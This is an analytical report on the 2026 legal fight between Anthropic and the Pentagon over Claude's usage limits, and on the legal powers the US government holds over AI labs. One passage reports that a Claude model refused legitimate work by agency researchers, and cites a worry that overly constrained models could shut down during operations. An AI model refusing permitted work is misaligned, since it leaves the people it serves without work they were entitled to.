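At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted that he would not let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how the military fights. In the post he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed a six-month phase-out. Hegseth announced the designation that day and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces.

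On 3 March Hegseth signed formal determinations under two procurement laws. The Pentagon notified Anthropic the next day, cancelled the company's contracts, began removing Claude from Pentagon systems and told contractors not to use Anthropic as a subcontractor on defence work, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Yet the two sides were still exchanging emails, and after the announcements of 27 February the Pentagon kept pursuing a contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

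These powers had rarely been used. Lawfare found one earlier case on public record, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. That order covered only intelligence agencies' contracts.

### OpenAI's deal

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*. The evening before, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in a memo that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic. He wrote that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and that humans should stay involved in high-stakes automated decisions.

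Altman proposed writing these limits into a contract differently. He wanted the contract to cover every use except those that were "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", and gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples. This presented the limits as a matter of law and engineering. OpenAI would keep its models in data centres and off the weapons. It also wanted to keep updating its security and monitoring, and to have researchers with security clearances track how the military used its models.

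Axios expected these proposals to meet the same objection as Anthropic's, because they too gave a company influence over government work. The Pentagon was also insisting that OpenAI and Google accept "all lawful purposes," as Elon Musk's xAI already had.

On 8 July OpenAI published principles for its national security work. It said its Pentagon contracts barred mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This list is slightly longer than Anthropic's. OpenAI also said that companies like itself should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", and that it supported legislation on the riskiest military uses.

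If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI much like those it had punished Anthropic for. This has at least two possible explanations. OpenAI's terms may be weaker than they sound, for instance if they forbid only what the law and Pentagon policy already forbid. Or the Pentagon may have cared less about the limits than about Anthropic's manner and its own loss of trust in the company. A short statement of principles can't settle this, because the effect of the limits depends on who decides whether a particular use breaks them, and outsiders can't see what happens on a classified network.

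### Why there were two court cases

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Congress had provided a different way to challenge each. Anthropic could contest the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers Defense Department contracts, in a federal trial court. It sued in San Francisco, where it also challenged Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. The designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, had to be challenged directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. A supplier has 60 days from the notice to file there (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

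On 26 March Lin blocked the government's measures while the case before her continued, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to do the same for the other designation. The United States was fighting Iran, and the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against courts managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. They acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, and agreed to hear it quickly.

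As a result, the second designation stayed in force throughout, and Anthropic's victories in California did not bring back its defence work.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco (Judge Lin) | D.C. Circuit (Judges Katsas, Rao and Henderson) |
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
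| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | Majority: no. Henderson: yes |
| Did the government retaliate against speech? | Yes | Majority: no. Henderson did not decide |

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, written after Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement. Its main argument was that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude and could tamper with it after the Pentagon had installed it. By the time Lin ruled, the government had retreated from that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can readily inspect. At a hearing in July, its lawyers had said that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon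 could not examine them as it would hardware. This opacity is a serious problem for a military buyer, but it applies to every lab's models.

The government's only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that it could not trust the company to protect the integrity of its models, because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and criticism of the Pentagon's views on AI. Lin thought this showed that the government had acted because of speech that the First Amendment protects. She also thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent with a fear of sabotage. It had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, had kept negotiating after the designation, and was still discussing work on Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. She concluded that the government had wanted "to make a public example" of the company for its "arrogance".

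The law gives the government more leeway over the speech of its own employees and contractors. Lin held that this looser test did not apply, and that Anthropic would have won under it anyway.

She also ruled that the government had penalised Anthropic without giving it a chance to respond or showing that the matter was too urgent to allow one. She found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that Hegseth had no legal authority to order contractors to stop doing business with the company, an order Lin called a "secondary boycott". But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim steps.

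A company that quietly refuses a contract term would get less help from this ruling. It could still argue that the government had misused the statute or denied it a hearing, but it could not argue that the government had punished it for public criticism.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion of 25 September, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. According to Steptoe, they asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and they resolved doubts about the law's meaning in the government's favour because the case concerned national security.

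Much of the case concerned the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 Act covers the risk that somebody will manipulate a product's design or operation in a way that denies, disrupts or otherwise affects its function. Anthropic argued that Congress meant sabotage, malicious code and compromised foreign technology, whereas Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Katsas replied that training a model to refuse is itself a deliberate manipulation of how it works, so in Anthropic's case manipulation was a "certainty" rather than a risk.

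The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority could therefore disagree with Lin's result without rejecting her reading of the other law. That law refers to an "adversary", which implies hostility, while the 2018 Act refers to "any person".

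Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon also cited as evidence Claude's earlier refusal to answer an agency's researchers. This was probably the 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin described. If so, the agency was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly.

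So the episode is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in battle. It does show that a Claude model can refuse legitimate work that Anthropic doesn't want to prevent, and a commander may not care whether Anthropic intended the refusal. The Pentagon's fear was reasonable to that extent. But other labs also train their models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading they all manipulate their products. In June Trump had addressed part of the problem for every supplier. He barred them from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

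The majority and Lin disagreed about retaliation. Anthropic had to prove that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government had acted against it, and that the speech was the cause. Katsas accepted the first two points but rejected the third because of the order of events (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it the 2025 contract. Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon went on negotiating. It acted against Anthropic only after he rejected the "all lawful uses" term.

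Katsas thought Hegseth's remarks about "virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology" were a poor basis for judging whether an official act was lawful. In any case, he wrote, Hegseth's post was mainly about the company's refusal to grant access. The majority also rejected the procedural complaint, because the Pentagon had promptly notified Anthropic and then given it a chance to contest the exclusion.

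Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 Act as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or manipulate it in similar ways, and she thought its history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She thought the law required malicious intent and would have struck down the designation on that ground alone, so she did not reach the First Amendment question. Of the four judges who gave final rulings, one found retaliation, two found none and one did not decide the question.

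The majority's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's opinions alone did not provoke the government, which had tolerated them for two years. It explains the end of the contract well, but does much less to explain why Trump ordered unrelated civilian agencies to drop Claude, or why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing even non-military business with Anthropic. Those measures were before Lin, not the D.C. Circuit, which may explain part of the disagreement. Amodei's public refusal of 26 February was also both a rejection of a contract term and protected speech, so the two courts could emphasise different evidence of motive.

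### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where there was no sign of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also said Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and repeated its claim of retaliation.

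Frazier criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own statements suggested it had other threats in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians also supported a rehearing (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). A think tank aligned with Trump opposed it, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that advanced AI poses to the world (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026).

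The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance for the court to settle, Foretek reported. That is hard to reconcile with the "novel and difficult questions" the panel had seen in April. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. News reports up to 3 December mention no decision.

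Michael restated the Pentagon's position on CNBC on 20 November. He said that Anthropic's terms banned using Claude for weapons development and battlefield management. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he argued that a product weapons developers cannot use is a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain, because those developers are part of it. His argument makes sense if the ban on weapons development exists, but RedState's account of the ruling lists weapons development among the uses that Anthropic allowed. Michael may have meant Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms, or he may have overstated his case.

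### How long the Pentagon took to replace Claude

Trump's six-month phase-out would have ended in late August. On 10 September Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It had moved Palantir's Maven Smart System months earlier. If Michael was right, the Pentagon took about six and a half months to replace Claude in nearly all of its classified AI work.

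The Pentagon still depended on the supplier it had called a danger. According to Freedom Bunker, it used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it made no sense to require Claude for up to six more months while banning other contractors from using it. The government could reasonably answer that switching off a model in wartime would also be dangerous, even if it no longer trusted the supplier.

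Michael said the Pentagon's earlier reliance on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute. It now uses several companies' models. He said the troops on Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had reason to present the change as a success. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed features missing from those systems, such as AI agents and access to email, so this is not really a comparison of the models.

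### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic's direct loss was its defence work, including what remained of the $200 million agreement. It told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and later said that the designation had cost it billions in business. No court has checked or awarded that sum. Customers who were unsure whether they could still use Claude may well have gone elsewhere, but Anthropic had an interest in showing judges a large loss.

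Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and defence contractors might have done the most harm, since many large American companies do some work for the Pentagon. Lin blocked that ban along with Trump's order to the civilian agencies. The narrower designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly. The firm also warned that the Pentagon might be exceeding its powers by telling contractors to keep Claude off certain systems even when they were not using it for Pentagon work.

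Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's products. In May Michael described Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and fixing software security flaws, as "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. When Lin ruled in August, officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas.

Investors seem to have treated the dispute as bearable. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on Nasdaq on 19 November, the most any company had raised in a stock-market debut, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. The shares closed 17 per cent above their offer price on the first day, but fell almost back to the offer price before trading opened on the morning of Michael's interview. Nobody can tell from these figures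 how much more Anthropic would have been worth without the designation.

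## What could the US government use to force an AI lab?

Cancelling Anthropic's contracts and designating it a supply-chain risk punished the company, but neither step could force it to supply Claude without its red lines. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use but never did, might have forced it to. The act is one of several laws that let the federal government compel a company, silence it or take it over. Congress wrote most of these laws before large AI models existed, so lawyers mostly have to argue by analogy about how they apply to a lab. The government could also turn to the All Writs Act, which the FBI tried to use against Apple, but only where a court already has a warrant or another order to carry out.

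### The Defense Production Act

Title I of the act lets the president require businesses to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. Officials do this by attaching a priority rating to an order. Wilfully refusing a rated order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. Most rated orders are routine. The Pentagon has estimated that it places about 300,000 a year, many of them for weapons parts.

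The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. This authority suits AI well because computing power is scarce and works the same way for any customer. The government could order a lab to serve the military before its paying users, or order a cloud company to set aside chips for defence work.

Before using Title I to control how a material is distributed across the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without causing real hardship. The statute applies this test only to controls on the civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service describes it as a condition on all of Title I. A lab therefore probably could not use it to resist a single rated order.

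The act also lets the government demand information. In October 2023 President Biden used this power to make developers report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the act still gives the government this power.

### Could the act change a model or its terms?

No court has decided whether the act could force a lab to drop its terms of use or build a different model. The answer probably depends on how much the government asks for.

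Under the Defense Production Act, the government could more easily order more of an existing service, delivered sooner, than the same model without the supplier's usage limits. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". A lab could argue that its ban on autonomous weapons is such a term because it applies to every customer. The government could answer that the phrase means price, credit and delivery, and that letting suppliers attach any condition they liked would defeat the act's purpose. This argument would be stronger against a lab that had already loosened its terms for the Pentagon, as Anthropic had, although Anthropic never loosened the two bans at issue.

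Claude Gov's limits on surveillance and weapons existed only in the contract, so removing them would have required no engineering. That makes Anthropic's position weaker than Apple's, because Anthropic could not object, as Apple did, that the government was forcing its staff to build something new.

The government would find it hardest to force a lab to retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain tasks. The same rules let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, so a lab could argue that a model with different behaviour is a different product. It could also use Apple's untested First Amendment argument.

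The government has a reasonable reply, because the act covers orders that a company is "capable" of performing, and its definition of services includes the development of critical technology. Agent Orange, the herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam, is a partial precedent. Its makers already sold herbicides commercially, but the government used the act to require them to produce a mixture to the military's own formula. In 2020 Trump invoked the act to make General Motors produce ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to make them with another company, so nobody tested whether the government could have forced it to. The Commerce Department could also rewrite its rules, though a court could hold that the new version went beyond the statute.

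The Defense Production Act would give a lab that obeyed some legal protection, because it shields companies from liability for harm that results from complying. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists this protection among the provisions that do not expire. But when Hercules, one of the makers of Agent Orange, paid to settle lawsuits by veterans, the government did not have to reimburse it. The Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1996, reasoning that the act offered immunity from claims but no repayment.

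The act doesn't ban companies from disclosing an order, but the government can classify the details of the work. A lab could ask the Commerce Department for an exception, but would normally have to comply while it waited. It could also ask a federal court to block the order, or refuse and defend itself if prosecuted. Judges tend to defer to the president on defence needs, particularly in wartime, so the lab would have a better chance of defeating a demand for a new model than one for faster delivery.

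### Is the act still in force?

Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, but it lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. The latest long extension ran out on 30 September 2026. On 2 September Trump signed a stopgap law that funds the government until 11 December and extends various expiring powers, as Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* reported. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), would move the act's expiry to 11 December as well.

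If the final law kept that clause, the act was in force in early December 2026 and had about a week left. The White House has asked Congress for another stopgap until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

A lapse would not fully protect a lab. Haynes Boone, a law firm that advised contractors during the 2025 lapse, said agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones, but could arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already carried a rating. So a lab without a rated contract would be safer during a lapse than a lab with one.

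Congress may also narrow the act. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. As of August, the Senate had no matching bill, according to the Congressional Research Service. The change might restrain a president less than it seems to, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are usually in force at once. A proposed amendment to the annual defence bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would limit controls on the civilian market to a year, with one extension of up to 180 days.

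Much of what presidents do under the act doesn't force companies to do anything. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that in June 2026 Trump invoked a section that lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government, to get weapons makers to work together on shortages during the Iran war.

### Section 702 directives

An AI lab also holds its users' conversations, and section 702 of FISA is the government's most important secret way to get them. Without an individual court order, the government can direct a company to hand over the communications of particular foreigners abroad and to give whatever help the collection requires. The FISA court approves the overall rules once a year, but not each target.

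Congress widened the group of companies that must assist in April 2024. The FISA court had ruled in 2022 that one unnamed company did not fall under the law, and an appeal court agreed in 2023. The *New York Times* reported that the dispute concerned a data centre. Congress then covered any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Senator Ron Wyden warned that this could reach almost anyone who maintains a company's network. The Justice Department told senators that it would apply the new wording only to the type of company in the court case, but a later administration could abandon that promise.

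A lab that offers a chatbot to the public probably fell under the law before 2024, because the older definition included companies that store or process data for the public over a network. The 2024 wording matters more for data centres and for firms that run models for other businesses. It also means the government may not need the lab at all, because officials can send the directive to a cloud company if it stores the conversations in readable form.

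A directive must be for collecting foreign intelligence, so it cannot make a lab supply its model for military operations. But the "assistance" it requires may include technical work. Yahoo reportedly adapted an existing filter for its 2015 email search. Many AI labs already run automated checks on conversations to catch misuse, so searching those conversations for an intelligence agency might require little new code. It is unknown whether the government could also make a lab alter how its model answers a target.

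A lab could ask the FISA court to cancel or change a directive, then appeal. Yahoo tried this and lost, and the public did not learn the details for six years. The lab must keep the collection secret and may publish the number of directives it gets only in broad bands and after a delay. The delay is 540 days when a directive covers a new kind of product, so a lab that received its first directive for a chatbot in December 2026 could not include it in a published count until the middle of 2028.

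### What the lapse of section 702 changed

In April 2026 the House voted 235 to 191 to extend section 702 to April 2029. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that vote and the Senate's 47 to 52 vote on 5 June against taking up the bill. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension 198 to 218, IBTimes UK reported, and the law lapsed the next day.

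Collection has continued under the FISA court's current yearly approval, which ends on 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the amount collected had not fallen substantially. He still wanted a prompt renewal so that internet companies would not refuse to comply.

His worry has some basis. In April 2024, hours before the law was due to expire, the *Washington Post* reported that two communications companies had told the NSA they would stop complying, even though the court's approval would remain valid for months. A lab that received its first directive after June 2026 could argue that the government no longer had the power to issue it. If a company has made that argument, the public may not learn of it for years.

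*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes an effort by senior Democrats on the intelligence committees to renew Section 702 of FISA before the new Congress sits in January. By 18 November lawmakers had not settled whether to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). More than two dozen advocacy groups oppose attaching it. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, they argue that AI makes it cheaper to analyse Americans' data in bulk. A lab could therefore contribute to surveillance both by handing over its users' conversations and by selling the model that analyses them.

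### National security letters

The FBI can send a national security letter without asking a judge. It can use the letter to demand basic customer records, such as a name, an address and length of service, for an investigation into terrorism or espionage. It cannot use the letter to obtain the contents of messages, so the letter could help the FBI learn who owns a chatbot account but not what that person asked.

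An AI lab might be able to argue that it does not have to answer a national security letter. The main statute authorizing these letters covers providers of electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages. Chatbot users usually write to a program rather than to one another, and no published ruling decides whether a chatbot counts as such a service. The lab's argument would be weaker if its product also let users message each other.

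Most national security letters come with a gag order, which a senior FBI official can impose by certifying that disclosure might endanger an investigation, national security or someone's safety. The recipient may still tell a lawyer and any staff needed to comply. Since 2015, a recipient that objects to the gag can notify the government, which must then ask a court to uphold it. The FBI must also review some gags as its investigation progresses.

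Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a national security letter in 2004 and sued. He could not publicly identify himself as the plaintiff until 2010, and a judge did not lift the last restrictions until 2015. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit upheld the gag rules for these letters against a challenge from two other companies. A lab can therefore fight a letter and may win, but it could take years before the lab was allowed to say so.

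### Secrecy orders, classification and export controls

Some laws restrict what a lab can publish, sell or tell its own staff, without making it work for the government. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention in a patent application secret if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security. The order can cover research the government didn't fund. Each order lasts a year, and officials can renew it indefinitely. Roughly 6,000 are in force. Breaking one can lead to up to two years in prison. Inventors can appeal an order to the Commerce Secretary and claim compensation.

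An AI lab can largely avoid this law by not applying for patents, because the patent office cannot issue an order about an application it never receives. Labs often keep training methods as trade secrets anyway.

The government can classify information that it owns or controls, or that others produce for it. It normally can't classify a lab's own research, but it may be able to classify the lab's work for the Pentagon. Once a model runs on a classified network, employees with clearances can face prosecution for revealing what they learn there, even to colleagues without clearances. The lab could then be unable to tell most of its safety researchers about a problem with its model.

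The government controls nuclear weapons information more strictly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts it even when private citizens produce it. In 1979 the government used the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on hydrogen bomb design, which the author had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case about six months later, after another publication had printed similar material. A lab whose model could work out such designs might not be free to publish its own test results.

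Export controls can restrict a lab's staff as well as its sales. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send a technology abroad, and showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. Many AI researchers in American labs are foreign citizens, so a strict rule could limit which of a lab's employees may work on its best model.

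In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the first export controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. The controls covered the most powerful models with unpublished weights. In May the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. The statute behind the rule remains, and it leaves companies few grounds other than constitutional ones to challenge an export decision in court. But a lab can usually talk about the restriction. When the Commerce Department wrote to the chip maker Nvidia in August 2022 to restrict sales to China, Nvidia told its investors within days.

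### Seizing the company

Presidents have occasionally taken over companies that would not cooperate. During the Second World War, Sewell Avery, who ran the retailer Montgomery Ward, refused a federal labour board's order to extend a union contract. In April 1944 President Roosevelt ordered the government to take over the company's Chicago premises, and soldiers carried Avery out of his office. The government returned the property in May, then seized stores and warehouses in several cities that December.

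The main legal issue was whether a wartime law that let the president seize plants needed for production covered Montgomery Ward, a retailer. A federal judge held that it did not, but an appeals court disagreed. The Army returned the property in October 1945, which made the dispute moot before the Supreme Court decided it. Although the company had a plausible legal argument, the government controlled its property for about ten months while the case was in court.

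The steel companies did much better. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued at once, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorised this order. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, which in 1947 had rejected letting the president seize plants in labour disputes.

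*Youngstown* would make it difficult for a president to take over an AI lab simply by declaring it vital to national security, but it does not stop Congress from authorising a seizure. The original Defense Production Act gave the president power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. That provision was written for factories, and the government would have to show that it covers an order for an AI model.

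Running a seized lab would also be harder than running a seized steel mill. The managers at the mills stayed in place and the workers went on making the same steel. The government could copy a lab's weights and run the model, but it would need skilled engineers to improve it, and the computers might belong to another company. A seizure would be almost impossible to hide, and the government would have to pay fair compensation for the property it took, which could be an enormous sum for a leading lab.

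### Pressure outside these laws

Officials can also threaten a company with consequences unrelated to the help they want, such as an investigation or a lost licence. The First Amendment limits such threats when officials aim to punish speech. The leading recent case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in May 2024.

After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, publicly urged insurers and banks to reconsider their links with gun groups. According to the NRA, she also told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if they stopped insuring such groups. The Supreme Court held that officials may criticise a speaker and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not coerce them in order to punish or suppress the speaker's views.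 It ruled that the NRA's allegations, if true, amounted to coercion.

The case is more like Hegseth's attempt to stop defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic than like a cancelled contract. In both, an official with power over other companies pressed them to cut off an organisation that had criticised government policy or promoted views the official disliked.

*Vullo* helps a lab less if the lab declines to sell, because the government can say it is responding to the refusal and not to anything the company said. The D.C. Circuit explained the Pentagon's action against Anthropic that way. A company that wins on the principle may also get no compensation. When the NRA's case went back to the Second Circuit, the court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A threat that an official makes in private is also hard to prove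 unless someone at the meeting will testify.

### What a lab could tell the public

| Demand or pressure | Could the lab discuss it publicly? | Who would hear its objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act order | Usually, except for classified details | Commerce Department, then an ordinary federal court |
| Section 702 directive | No, apart from delayed counts in broad bands | FISA court |
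| National security letter | Usually not until the gag ends | Federal court, often with the company's name hidden |
| Patent secrecy order | Not the invention itself | Commerce Secretary |
| Classification | Not the classified facts | Depends on the dispute, often in closed session |
| Export control | Usually | Commerce Department; courts on narrow grounds |
| Seizure | Yes | Federal court |
| Retaliation for speech | Yes | Federal court |

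An AI lab could probably publicly fight a demand to change its model or drop its terms, as Apple fought the FBI. But it might never be allowed to disclose a demand for its users' conversations. Classified work is the main way the first kind of demand could also become secret. If the government put a rated order inside a classified contract, the lab might be able to disclose that it was in a dispute but not what the Pentagon wanted the model to do.

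Congress might not hear about it either. In November 2026 Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Directs Federal Contractors To Work With White House*. They must also withhold information from Congress when told that the administration considers it subject to executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some internal matters from Congress. The order wouldn't cover a lab with no government contracts, so that lab would be freer to complain.

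## What decides whether a company can refuse?

Legal powers alone don't explain why the government treated Apple and Anthropic differently. In 2016 Apple objected to a court order, and the government did it no lasting harm. In 2026 Anthropic turned down a contract term, which it was legally free to do, and the government tried to cut it off from every company that works for the Pentagon.

People use "successful refusal" to mean three outcomes. The company may avoid the act it objects to, survive the refusal without crippling losses, or stop the state from getting what it wanted.

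| Case | Did the company avoid the act? | Did it survive refusing? | Did it stop the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone companies A, B and C, from 2001 | No, they agreed | Does not apply | No |
| Companies F and G, 2002–03 | Yes | Yes, with no recorded penalty | No, the NSA had A, B and C |
| Yahoo, 2007–08 | No, it complied after losing in court | Yes | No, but it caused some delay |
| Lavabit, 2013 | No, it gave up its keys | No | Partly, the FBI lost six weeks of data and everything after the shutdown |
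| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Not for that phone, but the FBI got no reusable tool from Apple |
| Apple in Britain, from 2025 | Yes, as far as outsiders know | Yes, without one feature there | Partly, for customers outside Britain |
| Google and Maven, 2018 | Only after 18 months of work | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Yes, as far as it can tell | Yes, without its defence business | No, the Pentagon moved to other suppliers |

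No company in the table managed all three. Lavabit did worst on the first two but obstructed the investigation more than most because its owner was willing to shut down the service that investigators wanted to monitor, which companies that intend to stay in business can rarely do.

Anthropic's last score is debatable. The Pentagon denied any interest in the two uses at issue, so there may have been nothing to stop. It demanded a supplier that set no limits of its own. Nobody outside the classified networks can tell whether any model now does either of the things Anthropic banned.

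### Six factors

| Factor | Phone companies and the NSA | Apple and the FBI | Google and Maven | Anthropic and the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form of the demand | Informal request, with court orders only later | Court order under a law of doubtful reach | Contract already signed | Purchase condition, backed by threats |
| Publicity | Secret for four years | Public from the first day | Secret for about six months | Private talks, then a very public quarrel |
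| Substitute suppliers | Almost none for the cables and switches | None for signed software, one for the data | Several | Few at first, several within months |
| Dependence on the state | High | Low | Low | Small in revenue, larger through partners |
| Did refusing serve the business? | Not while the programme was secret | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
| Could the state act without the company's continued help? | No | Yes, once a hacking firm helped | Yes | Yes, for some months |

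The legal form of a demand determines what happens if the company does nothing. An unanswered request lapses, an unsigned contract loses the company a sale, and an ignored court order leads to fines. The clearest example is the NSA, which wanted similar data from two internet companies. In 2002 it had no order to show Company F, and the company never took part. In 2007 it gave Yahoo a directive backed by a statute, and Yahoo complied after losing in court.

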